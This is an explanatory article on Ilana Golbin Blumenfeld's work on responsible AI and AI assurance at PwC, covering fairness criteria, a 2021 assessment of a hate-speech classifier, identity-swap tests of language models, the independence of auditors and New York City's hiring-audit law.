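# Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld on AI assurance and the independent auditing of AI systems

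## Who is Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, and what does she mean by responsible AI?

Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld is a data scientist at PwC, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, and has led its work on responsible AI since 2018. Responsible AI is a loose term for what an organisation does to keep its AI systems from harming people or failing in use. This includes testing models for discrimination, working out how they reach their results, and deciding who answers for mistakes. An organisation may also want to show regulators, customers or its own board that it has done these things properly. It can do so through AI assurance, which is work that gives people outside a project evidence-based confidence in claims about an AI system or how an organisation manages it.

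Golbin, as she is named on most of her earlier work, came to assurance from the technical side. She was a manager in PwC's artificial intelligence accelerator in July 2018, when the technology news site SiliconANGLE interviewed her for *Decoding the black box of AI* (2018). By 2021 she was a director in the firm's emerging technology group. There she applied machine learning and simulation to clients' problems, such as how to launch new services and analyse geographic data, according to IAPP's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, a speaker page from an association of privacy professionals. She then moved to Digital Assurance and Transparency, where the World Economic Forum's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld* page lists her as a director. By 2025 she was a principal in that group, a partner-level rank. Advertising Week's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, a biography for a conference that year, credits her with more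 than 15 years of building and assessing models, and with advising governments and regulators. Speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, so they are good evidence of job titles and weaker evidence of influence.

### Advising a client and giving assurance about one

The emerging technology group mostly gave advice. A lender's credit model is a simple way to show how an assurance group's work differs. Golbin and Anand Rao, then PwC's global leader for AI, used such a model in *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?*, a 2019 article in the firm's management magazine, strategy+business. In their example, a credit card company trains a model on its past customers to sort new applicants into good and bad risks. The company wants to treat men and women fairly.

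An adviser works for the company's managers and might help them clean the data, choose a test for discrimination and retrain the model. The managers are free to ignore the advice. Assurance is for people outside the company, such as a regulator or a bank considering buying its loans. They need a conclusion they can rely on, from someone with enough evidence to support it and no stake in the result.

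To reach a conclusion, the assessor needs *criteria*, the benchmarks for measuring the system or the organisation. Suppose the lender adopts two. The model must make errors at the same rate for men and for women, and a risk manager must approve each new version's test results before it goes live. This approval is a *control*, a procedure meant to prevent or detect a failure. An *audit* is a structured examination against the criteria that ends in reported findings. Here the auditor would rerun the error test on recent applications, check a sample of past releases for the approvals, and perhaps report that two releases out of ten went live without one. An *attestation* is the most formal of these exercises. The lender might state in writing that its model met the criteria all year, and an independent accountant would report a conclusion on that statement. Writers on AI disagree about whether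 an audit is a kind of assurance or a separate activity.

PwC sells both advice and assurance. *PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients* notes that the firm had advised on responsible AI, and tested and validated systems, for years before it offered independent assurance. *Building trust in your AI systems* describes a PwC service that starts by assessing whether a client is ready and goes as far as formal independent assurance.

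The choice of criteria can decide the result of an audit. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for the card, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. The model approves 90% of the good risks and 10% of the bad risks in each group, so it approves 740 men (720 good risks and 20 bad) and 580 women (540 and 40). It passes a test for equal error rates. *9 ethical AI principles for organizations to follow* (Golbin and Axente, 2021) gives the four-fifths rule, a test from American hiring law, as an example of how one regulator measures equal opportunity. Under that rule, the group with the lower selection rate should reach at least 80% of the other group's rate. The model fails this test because the women's rate of 58% is about 78% of the men's rate of 74%.

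Rao and Golbin generalized from conflicts like this one. They counted at least 20 mathematical definitions of fairness and argued that a company that picks one will violate some aspect of the others, so no AI system can be fair in every sense. This is a little too strong. If men and women in the example repaid at the same rate, equal error rates would produce equal approval rates, and the model would pass both tests. But groups often differ in the historical data, and then someone has to choose which definition to use.

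In the 2019 article, the company's leaders work with their data scientists to decide which criteria the lender's model should meet. The leaders try to balance the risk team's wish for few bad debts against the marketing team's wish to issue many cards. The article treats applicants as people whom the decision will affect and to whom the company should be able to explain itself. Two years later, Golbin and Axente wrote that "key stakeholders", a wider group, should define what fairness means for them, but did not explain how a company should settle disagreements within that group. An assessor who comes in later has to work with the criteria already chosen. A clean report would mean that the model met those criteria, and a rejected applicant could still reasonably object to them.

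### The argument of March 2021

Golbin set out her general position in PwC's *Responsible AI* (2021), a 14-minute episode of the firm's podcast *Tech While You Trek*. The host first asked, half-jokingly, whether responsible AI meant stopping robots from killing everyone. She replied that general AI, by which she meant something like sentient machines taking over, was a very long way off. She said this in March 2021, some twenty months before the release of ChatGPT, so the date matters when quoting her.

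She was worried about automated systems that were already in use. They were helping to decide who received social benefits, who got through the first rounds of a job application, who could borrow money and, in a few cases, who could have a vaccine. Police forces were using facial recognition, which had wrongly flagged people as possible criminals. She wanted organisations to deal with these harms first, and also to think about risks that might come later. The case for dealing with present harms does not depend on her forecast of when general AI will arrive, since a person who wrongly loses a benefit is worse off regardless. The forecast matters more to how she ranked present and later risks, because someone who expected very capable systems soon could accept all her examples and still divide the effort differently.

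She disagreed with her host about the causes of bias. He suggested that the data for recognising all kinds of faces existed and that programmers had built the systems badly. She said this was not necessarily so, because developers often train on open collections of faces that researchers put together for academic purposes, and those collections do not represent everyone equally. Historical records have a related defect, because they show how an institution behaved in the past, which may not be how anyone wants it to behave now. The development team is another source of bias. People tend to check that a product works for users who look like themselves, so a team with similar backgrounds and outlooks will miss faults that a more varied team would catch. If she is right, the origin of the data and the make-up of the team are also evidence for an assessor, who would see only part of the problem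 by testing the finished model.

This also means that nobody can promise a system without bias. Golbin said she disliked the term "bias free" because she did not believe bias could ever be removed entirely, and she preferred "bias aware". She then pointed to a trade-off with privacy, because an organisation needs to know who belongs to which group to show that its system treats groups alike. The lender in the example above could not have calculated either of its two results without recording whether applicants were men or women. Gender is a protected attribute, meaning that law or policy prohibits discrimination based on it, and a company careful about privacy might decline to collect it.

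Her remedy was governance, meaning rules about who decides, who checks and who is answerable. She counted well over 120 organisations that had adopted ethical principles for AI. She welcomed that, but thought most of them were stuck on what to do next. She gave the example of cloud computing vendors, which had begun building bias tests into their products. A customer can run such a test and get a number, but the vendor's definition of fairness is probably not the one the customer would choose, because nobody at the customer has told the developers what that is.

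The process she proposed starts when someone first suggests a use for AI. The organisation asks what could go wrong, what data it will use and who will be responsible, and it sends sensitive uses to a stricter review. People other than the developers then check the system, and a third group checks the controls, an arrangement known as the three lines. She said that in the vast majority of cases most of this did not exist, and companies put a model into production and waited to see what happened. This is a practitioner's impression, since she gave no figures, and her firm sold help with the gap she was describing.

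The question of whether to build the system at all comes before any of these checks. Golbin thought developers asked it too rarely and were more inclined to begin with "wouldn't it be cool if". This part of her position is the hardest to fit with assurance. An assessor can confirm that a lender met to discuss whether to use a model and recorded its reasons, but it is much harder to judge against a written benchmark whether the lender made the right decision.

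Three months later, Golbin and Maria Axente, who led responsible AI at PwC in the UK, wrote about the problem of principles in an article for the World Economic Forum. They reported that they had reviewed more than 90 published sets, containing over 200 principles, and reduced them to nine. Some, such as interpretability and reliability, are necessary for finding out whether a system is ethical, since nobody can tell whether a model is fair without knowing how it works. Others, such as accountability and human agency, describe how a system should behave. Every type of organisation put fairness high on its list. Safety was more common in industries that handle physical assets, and few organisations other than public bodies and associations treated obeying the law as an ethical principle.

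In that article, the nine principles are only a starting point. An organisation has to interpret each one according to local law and custom, tie it to specific human rights and to its own values, and turn it into practices that someone can monitor. For example, "be fair" gives a developer in the US or the UK very little guidance and gives an auditor nothing to measure. The American hiring regulator uses a ratio, while the UK's Equality Act forbids direct and indirect discrimination, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

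### Other interviews, talks and papers

Several of these ideas go back to the 2018 interview. Golbin told SiliconANGLE that companies needed to build explainability into their models so they could understand what the models were doing and tell customers. She suggested judging a use of AI by its criticality, meaning how badly the technology could hurt someone, and by vulnerability, which she used in an unusual sense to mean how willing a customer is to use the technology and accept its decisions. She also wanted each company to have a central set of controls with "centralized assurance, an auditing process" that senior management would impose on everybody. This is her earliest public remark on AI assurance, and she had in mind a company checking itself. She recommended this as the best way to get AI widely adopted.

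Golbin, Rao and colleagues wrote *Responsible AI: A Primer for the Legal Community* (2020), a six-page paper in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on big data. EqualAI, a non-profit organisation that works on bias in AI, later interviewed her in a 46-minute episode that Metacast's *Does sci-fi help or hinder AI understanding?* (2022) dates to 24 February 2022. According to EqualAI's *Does sci-fi help or hinder AI understanding?*, she discussed the principles she applied to AI systems both inside PwC and when advising clients. She also presented science fiction as a help in governance.

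Notable, a company that sells automation to healthcare providers, released *Responsible AI and its application in healthcare with Ilana Golbin* (2023) in August of that year. The company's chief medical officer interviewed Golbin about who in an organisation usually owns responsible AI, and how the task differs for those who build a system and those who only use one. She compared good governance to the rules of the road, which let drivers go quickly because everyone knows what to expect. Notable's outline includes a segment on why responsible AI should fit within an organisation's existing governance. In 2021 Golbin had put more weight on a structure designed specifically for AI, separate from data or privacy governance. She also said then that companies could build on what they had, so the difference is probably one of emphasis.

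Her two most recent academic papers, each with sixteen authors, are proposals for discussion sessions at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Tahaei, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) proposed 75 minutes of group work to map the field. It cited a survey in which the American public was more likely to put safety, privacy and performance first, while people who work on AI leaned towards fairness, dignity and inclusiveness. If a company lets its own specialists choose the criteria, their choices may therefore not match the public's priorities. More than 100 people came to the session and formed 12 groups.

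The following year Constantinides, Tahaei and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Regulations on the Use of AI and Generative AI*, proposed a second session, on regulation, governance and accountability. They also reviewed studies of the software toolkits that developers use to check for bias or explain a model. In those studies, data scientists often struggled to understand the charts these tools produce, and less experienced users used only a narrow range of measures. Constantinides and colleagues concluded that toolkits tend to offer technical answers to problems that are partly social. Golbin, one of the paper's sixteen authors, had made a similar complaint about the cloud vendors in 2021, but it is not possible to tell which passages of the paper she wrote.

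Her talks have followed the policy debate. She spoke to IAPP audiences about AI for privacy professionals in 2021 and 2022 and took part in a training forum on AI governance in 2023. In 2025 she spoke in London about the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 statement in which governments agreed to work together on the risks of the most capable AI models. That subject is quite different from the loans and job applications discussed on the podcast.

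Golbin has said little publicly about assurance itself. The page *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only the two CHI proposals under her present name. The primer for lawyers appeared under her earlier name. She wrote it and the 2019 and 2021 articles with colleagues. She speaks alone only in interviews, where she discusses assurance a few sentences at a time. PwC's pages about its assurance service are the firm's statements, so they do not establish her own views. PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025) presented Jennifer Kosar as the firm's US AI Assurance Leader.

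## What did Golbin and her colleagues test when they assessed a model?

In *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Golbin and five PwC colleagues examined a small model for detecting hate speech on Twitter. The paper shows in detail how an assessor might test a model. Golbin is listed fifth, and a note credits the first three authors with equal contributions, so they may have contributed more of the details than she did.

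Golbin and her colleagues wanted to connect general guidelines with technical papers. The guidelines call for fairness and transparency but do not specify what to measure, while the papers offer precise measures of single properties but rarely relate the results to an ethical requirement. Hate speech detection was a good case for this because a system that removes abuse can also remove harmless comments, and may do so more often for some groups than for others.

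They took their guidelines from the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a checklist of seven requirements that an expert group drew up for the European Commission. They used a test of accuracy to assess technical robustness and safety, three tests of bias to assess non-discrimination and fairness, and two explanation methods to assess transparency. Their only comment on environmental well-being was that the model was small enough to train on a laptop. They did not test its resistance to cyber-attacks because the developers had trained it offline on data they considered reliable, and they left out privacy because the tweets were already public.

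The mapping leaves out the other two requirements, human oversight and accountability, which are the closest to the governance questions that Golbin put first on the podcast that year. Even with perfect results on every test, a client would not have learned from them who had approved the model or who would answer for its mistakes.

### The model and its labels

A separate team at PwC had built the model as a proof of concept. It was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a text to detect informative sequences of words. The model turned each word into 300 numbers, passed 32 filters over them and produced a probability that the comment was hateful. The developers trained it on 34,220 tweets and set aside 3,803 for testing.

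The model labelled 88% of the test tweets correctly. It caught 87% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that called everything hateful would have scored 66%. The results table lists 1,031 harmless and 2,502 hateful tweets, which add up to 3,533, but the stated total is 3,803. The 1,031 is probably 1,301 with two digits swapped, since that number would give the stated total and fit the other figures in the table.

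A more serious problem is what "hateful" meant. The tweets came from two public datasets. The first comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), for which crowd workers marked each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the same tweets and counted 1,430 hateful and 19,190 offensive ones. The second dataset comes from *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019). Its training portion has 4,400 offensive tweets, including some that swear at nobody in particular.

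The developers apparently counted every offensive tweet as hateful. The full data had 25,020 hateful and offensive tweets, and the test set, which was a tenth of the data, had exactly a tenth as many "hateful" tweets, 2,502. The original coders had labeled only 1,430 of the 25,020 as hate speech. Another 1,074, from the second dataset, insulted a group, which is often what people mean by hate speech. Even with those, only about one in ten of the "hateful" tweets would qualify.

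Davidson and colleagues had warned against merging the two categories, because it labels many people as hate speakers when they are only being crude. If the calculation is right, PwC's model was a detector of offensive language, and its accuracy is weak evidence that it could recognise hate speech. Singh and colleagues did not raise this point, and took the labels as given when they checked the model against them.

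### Bias in the data and in the word embeddings

Tweets don't come with a column for gender, as a lender's records may, so the assessors first had to find out which tweets mentioned which groups. They searched the tweets for words from a list, such as pronouns and professions, and ran a program that tags the names of nationalities, religions and political groups. Then they compared how often each group came up in hateful and in harmless tweets.

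The word "gay" appeared in 0.39% of the hateful tweets and 0.13% of the harmless ones. A model trained on such data may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. References to men were less common in hateful tweets (11.5%) than in harmless ones (17.4%), while references to women were slightly more common in hateful tweets (12.3%) than in harmless ones (11.5%).

The evidence on religion is much weaker. Singh and colleagues inferred a bias because references to Islam occurred in 0.10% of hateful tweets and references to Christianity in 0.07%. Given the class sizes above, that is about 23 tweets versus 16. References to Islam were also rarer in hateful tweets than in harmless ones (0.15%), which gives little reason to think a model trained on this data would link Islam with hate.

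The next test concerned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The assessors took 501 words that ought to be neutral between groups, such as "admirable" and "miserable", and measured how close each one was to a set of words for each group. The mean absolute difference between two groups is

MAE = (1/*m*) × Σ |*x*₁ⱼ − *x*₂ⱼ|

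where *m* is the number of neutral words, *x*₁ⱼ is the average similarity between neutral word *j* and the words for the first group, and *x*₂ⱼ is the same for the second group. Suppose "miserable" had a similarity of 0.20 to the male words and 0.26 to the female words. It would add 0.06 to the sum. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a word that leans towards men cannot cancel one that leans towards women. For ethnicity, where there were three groups, the assessors averaged the result over all the pairs.

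They found more bias for religion than for gender, which may be partly due to the word lists. The gender lists consist mostly of counterparts, such as "king" and "queen". But the list for Islam includes "sultan", "turban" and "veil", while the list for Christianity includes "baptism", "salvation" and "trinity", so the two differ in subject as well as in religion.

Such a score is also a doubtful predictor of how a finished system will behave. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) raised and lowered the bias in word embeddings, built hundreds of models on them and measured the bias of each model. Two of their three tasks were hate speech detection, in English and in Spanish. They used a different embedding score from PwC's, and found no relationship between that score and the models' bias that held across tasks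 and languages. They advised testing the application directly. Singh and colleagues partly agreed, since they described embedding bias as a possible cause of unfairness and the classifier's bias as the actual measure of it.

The evidence is more mixed for large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, as a review of earlier studies in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) shows. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared four models' gender stereotypes about jobs before and after giving them a task in a prompt, and found a correlation of at least 0.94. That is a good reason to test the underlying model as well as the product. But they compared the models' behavior in two settings rather than measuring distances between words, so their result does not support the embedding test.

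### What it means to favour a group

Singh and colleagues then examined the classifier's decisions. On real hateful tweets, the average probability it gave that a tweet was hateful was 85.6% when the tweet mentioned women and 80.4% when it mentioned men. On harmless tweets, the averages were 14.0% and 15.4%. These gaps are hard to interpret because people write different things about men and women, so the rest of the tweet may explain them.

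A counterfactual test deals with that by changing only one feature of the text. The assessors swapped the gender in each comment, for instance replacing "guy" with "gal" and "he" with "she", and ran the model again. It favoured the female version in 55.9% of comments and the male version in 43.4%. In the remaining 0.7%, the probability was the same to four decimal places.

Here, the model "favours" the version of a comment for which it is more confident of the correct label. That means a lower probability of hate for a harmless comment and a higher one for a hateful comment. One of the paper's examples is a tweet, labelled hateful, that calls a man a fool. The model gave it a 98.11% probability of being hateful, which rose to 98.91% when the man was swapped for a woman, so the comment counted as favouring women.

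That example also shows the main weakness of the percentages. A change of less than one point counts as much as a change of fifty, and here the comment would stay well above any likely threshold for removal. Singh and colleagues introduced the test by asking whether a swap could turn a correct decision into a wrong one, but they did not report how many decisions changed, which a moderator would need to know more than the 55.9%.

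### A score that hides a difference

The assessors also wrote their own test sentences, from templates such as "I am a [religion] person, ask me anything". This let them control both the group and the correct label, although the sentences may not resemble what people actually post. They combined the results into one score for a chosen reference group:

CB = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *g*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability of hate for sentence *i* about the reference group, and *q*ᵢ is its average probability for the same sentence about the other groups. The last term, *g*ᵢ, is −1 for a harmless sentence and +1 for a hateful one. A positive score means that the model favours the reference group, in the sense just described. The score was −0.0067 with Islam as the reference group, and Singh and colleagues read this as slightly favouring Christianity. It was 0.0737 with men as the reference group.

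The paper's appendix gives the average probabilities behind these scores, which can be used to check what the formula does. The last two columns below are new calculations, in percentage points per sentence.

| Sentences | Reference group | Other group | Difference | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, religion | Islam 15.6% | Christianity 11.2% | +4.4 | −4.4 |
| Hateful, religion | Islam 67.9% | Christianity 63.5% | +4.4 | +4.4 |
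| Harmless, gender | Male 12.9% | Female 13.4% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hateful, gender | Male 57.4% | Female 57.2% | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The model rated sentences about Islam 4.4 points more hateful than the same sentences about Christianity, whether they were hateful or not. The formula gives the gap for harmless sentences and the gap for hateful ones opposite signs, so with equal numbers of each they cancel out and the score is close to zero. The gender gaps are far smaller, but they have the same sign and add up, so the gender score is eleven times the size of the religion score.

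The formula has some justification, because with equal numbers it compares how well the model separates hateful from harmless sentences for each group. That separation is 52.3 points for both religions, so a developer who cares only about telling the two kinds of sentence apart could call the model even-handed. A Muslim user could reasonably disagree, because the model rates harmless sentences about Muslims closer to whatever threshold the platform uses for removal. Singh and colleagues noticed the pattern in the averages and wrote that the model seemed to treat all talk of Islam as more hateful. Someone who saw only the score would have missed this and worried about gender instead.

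The formula also sums over the sentences without dividing by their number, so a longer test produces a larger score. That would make it hard to set a pass mark for an audit.

Taking absolute values, as the assessors had done for the embeddings, would have prevented the cancellation. Sivakumar and colleagues do this in their measure of job stereotypes, so a model that ties one job to men and another to women cannot score zero. Using absolute values on PwC's averages would give 4.4 points for religion and 0.35 for gender. Absolute values lose the direction of the bias, but an assessor can keep both its size and direction by reporting harmless and hateful sentences separately.

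### Explaining the model's decisions

For the transparency requirement, the assessors tried two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of a text, usually by deleting words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. In one political tweet, "filthy" and "sick" pushed the model towards a "hateful" label, while "vote" and "liberals" pushed it the other way. SHAP estimates how much each word contributes to the output across many combinations of words, and the assessors used it to describe the model as a whole. They found that profanity contributed most to the model's "hateful" decisions.

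Singh and colleagues took this as useful evidence about what drives hate. It could also have been a warning, because a model that had learned to detect swearing would produce the same result. A model would probably learn to do that if its developers had labelled crude tweets as hateful.

An explanation also has to suit its audience. In *Curating Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Business Stakeholders*, Golbin, Lim and Galla (2019) set out what end users, technical staff, business sponsors and regulators might need. They thought that most research served the first two groups, and they worked through an example from financial services. The LIME chart may help a moderator understand one decision, but a regulator would probably want to know how often the model gets such decisions wrong, and for whom.

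Both tools work with any model that takes in text and returns a score, so an assessor can still use them on large language models. But their explanations may be wrong. LIME's simple formula is a stand-in for the model, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that what is true of a stand-in may not be true of the original. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a version that tests the model on fluent rewrites instead of texts with words removed. This makes the explanations more stable, but they may still not identify the real causes of a decision.

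Language models can also explain their decisions in plain words, which is convenient but requires another check. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treated a model's stated reasons for a lending decision as unverified claims and compared them with SHAP's results. Each case took about 440 calls to the model. An assessor could do this for a sample of applications, but perhaps not for all.

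### Identity swaps in language models

Of all the tests in the 2021 paper, the identity swap has lasted best. It needs no access to a model's training data or internal workings, which providers of large language models seldom share. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used it on four such models in September 2026. They took 421 templates from the test suite by Röttger and colleagues and filled each one with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each group they calculated

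Δ = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. They did this separately for hateful and harmless statements, so the two could not cancel.

All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful statements and its accuracy on harmless ones. A client who saw only that figure would probably have accepted any of them. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was small or absent in the other two models.

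Röttger and colleagues had already found that a model trained on the Davidson tweets classified only 35% of the test statements about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. According to Davidson and colleagues, their coders tended to see sexist words as offensive rather than hateful, which is a likely reason for the gap. PwC's model showed the opposite tendency on real tweets, perhaps because its labels counted both offensive and hateful language as hateful.

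Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 treated a statement that the speaker could not stand "women like you" as personal dislike of one individual. When the same sentence was about trans people, Hy4 called it hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 had missed hate against women. Wang and Song do not assume that the stated reasons caused the decisions. But a moderator may rely on those reasons, so an assessor has grounds to check whether a model states the same rule for everyone.

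Wang and Song added a better definition to the prompt, one that listed sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants, whom the definition did not mention, grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a model applies a criterion just because it is in the prompt.

The swaps also showed that some differences between groups came from the choice of test sentences. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. Most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Much of it had come from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for their own use, which the test suite included only for some groups.

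These results come from short, artificial sentences in English and from four models by Chinese companies, so they do not show how often the same errors occur on a real platform. An identity swap is also a valid test only if both versions of a sentence deserve the same label. For a reclaimed slur, the right label depends on who is speaking, and there may be no equivalent word for another group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight moderation systems and general-purpose models on 300 real posts containing slurs, labelled by members of the communities concerned. None reliably matched those labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. In cases like these, an assessor needs judgments from members of the communities concerned, and PwC's process in 2021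 had no step for collecting them.

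## Who should assess an AI system, and how independent must they be?

The people who tested the hate speech model worked for the same firm as the people who built it, but Singh and colleagues still called their assessment independent. In an appendix, they follow the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, in defining independence as freedom from conditions that could keep an assessor from judging impartially, a definition that an employee can meet. They also adapted three levels of assessment that are common in auditing.

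In a *first-party* assessment, a team inside the organisation that owns the system examines it. The team must have had no part in developing the system and no stake in the result. In a *second-party* assessment, an outside contractor examines the system on behalf of a customer. In a *third-party* assessment, an assessor independent of both the organisation and its customer judges whether the system meets stated criteria.

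In the credit model example, a bank might be thinking of buying the lender's loans. If members of the lender's staff who did not build the model rerun the error test, that is a first-party assessment. If the bank hires a consultancy to examine the model, that is a second-party assessment. If a certification body that works for neither side checks the model against a published standard, that is a third-party assessment.

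The three lines that Golbin described on PwC's podcast in March 2021 divide duties inside the lender. Its data scientists build the model, a risk team independently reruns the error test, and internal auditors check whether the risk team did so before each release. The lender pays all of them, so even the internal auditors can offer only a first-party assessment.

The appendix, published that August, draws the lines differently, with the builders, their managers and the people in charge of risk assessment in the first two lines and the independent assessors close to the third. A lender that followed the appendix could end up with one independent review of the model and nobody to check the reviewers, whereas the podcast version includes that check. Golbin wrote the paper with five others, so the appendix may reflect a colleague's view. The difference hardly matters where most of the structure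 is missing, as she thought it was for the vast majority of AI applications.

### What a first-party study can show

The paper's conclusion describes the study as a first-party assessment, which was enough to try out the method. Singh and colleagues used the finished model only to make predictions, so someone who did not know its architecture could repeat the work. They also published results unfavorable to their colleagues, such as the model's higher scores for sentences about Islam.

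The study is much weaker evidence that an internal team can stay independent under pressure. The model was a proof of concept, so a bad result would probably have done PwC little harm. An assessor at the lender might have to delay a product that the sales team had already announced. The study also doesn't show whether an outsider could have done the same work, because the developers handed over the model and the test data.

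Assessors can be impartial about a model and still adopt its builders' assumptions. Although these assessors were separate from the developers, they accepted the labels, which apparently counted any offensive tweet as hateful.

### Access and distance

According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field, internal teams have good access to the systems they examine and are well placed to get faults fixed, but their employers rarely publish the findings, and outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone acted on them. In one exception, it became public in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because each organisation does them in its own way.

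Outsiders can publish what they like if they can get the evidence. The news organisation ProPublica had no contract with the vendor of a program that scored American defendants on their risk of reoffending. It analysed the program and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Most outsiders have less evidence than ProPublica had. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the history of auditing in other industries, where auditors have struggled to get access and companies have compromised the auditors they chose and paid.

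Hiring a contractor is a compromise between the two, but it has caused problems too. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, let outside researchers examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. It then promoted the resulting paper as a third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees had co-authored the paper. HireVue, another company that screens candidates, commissioned an audit but would show the report only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

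Part of the disagreement is over what "third-party" means. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a third-party auditor has no contract with the company it audits, so any firm that the lender pays is a second-party auditor. The survey classifies an AI ethics lead at Deloitte UK, a competitor of PwC, as second-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) does the same with the "big four" firms, which include PwC. The 2021 appendix classifies assessors by whose behalf they act on and doesn't mention who pays. Under that definition, a firm could take the lender's money, test the model against a public standard and call its work third-party. Readers who see the term on a report would therefore still need to find out who paid for the work.

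### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried making outside audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants who get through, and then an impact ratio:

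impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio of 1.00 means the group does as well as the most successful one. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a poor ratio as long as it publishes the figure. Many American employers compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 0.80.

PwC (2026) published the results of an audit of this kind for a tool it was about to use on applications to the firm. An outside auditor, whom PwC does not name, finished the audit on 21 May 2026. PwC is the audited party here, and its notice does not mention Golbin.

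| Group | Impact ratio | Selection rate | Passed | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.00 | 78.53% | 41,972 | 53,448 |
| Female | 0.97 | 76.32% | 25,627 | 33,578 |
| Two or more races | 1.00 | 86.22% | 3,410 | 3,955 |
| White | 1.00 | 86.17% | 21,081 | 24,464 |
| Black or African American | 0.97 | 83.21% | 5,450 | 6,550 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.93 | 80.27% | 5,357 | 6,674 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 70.27% | 29,312 | 41,715 |

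Asian applicants have the lowest ratio. Their selection rate is 29,312 ÷ 41,715, and the highest rate, for people of two or more races, is 3,410 ÷ 3,955. Dividing the first rate by the second gives just under 0.815, which PwC reports as 0.81. That is slightly above four-fifths (0.80), and it would have fallen below if 539 fewer Asian applicants had passed.

The ratio also gives little idea of how many people a gap affects. Asian applicants made up half of those whose race was known. If they had passed at the same rate as white applicants, about 6,600 more of them would have passed. This does not prove discrimination, because the groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications, and the ratio would be 0.81 whatever the reason. An auditor would need evidence of who could do the job to find out whether the process turned away good candidates more often in one group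 than in another.

It is also unclear what the figures measure. They come from applications made between June 2025 and April 2026, before PwC had deployed the tool. PwC does not explain whether the auditor ran the tool on those applications or simply counted the results of the earlier process. If the auditor only counted earlier results, the table describes how PwC used to select people and gives a candidate no information about the tool. The audit started with 95,715 records, but the race figures cover only 83,358. The rest were incomplete, lacked the applicant's race or were flagged for manual review, and the flagged ones may well have included the hardest decisions.

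The audits omit age, disability and religion because the law does not require testing for them. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", on the grounds that these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

Pooling can hide a problem as well. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An invented example shows one way this could happen. An employer has two vacancies, and 500 men and 500 women apply for each. The tool passes 400 men and 250 women for one job, and 250 men and 400 women for the other. Overall, 65% of each sex pass and the impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for each job separately is 0.63. PwC's table pools all applications.

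### Who checks the auditors in New York?

Few employers published a table in the law's first months. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) describes a study by two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society. The researchers interviewed 17 practitioners and experts according to the report's summary, or 15 according to its methods section, and could find only about 20 employers in the city with published audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the number at 25 that September and reported that two of those employers had since taken their audits down.

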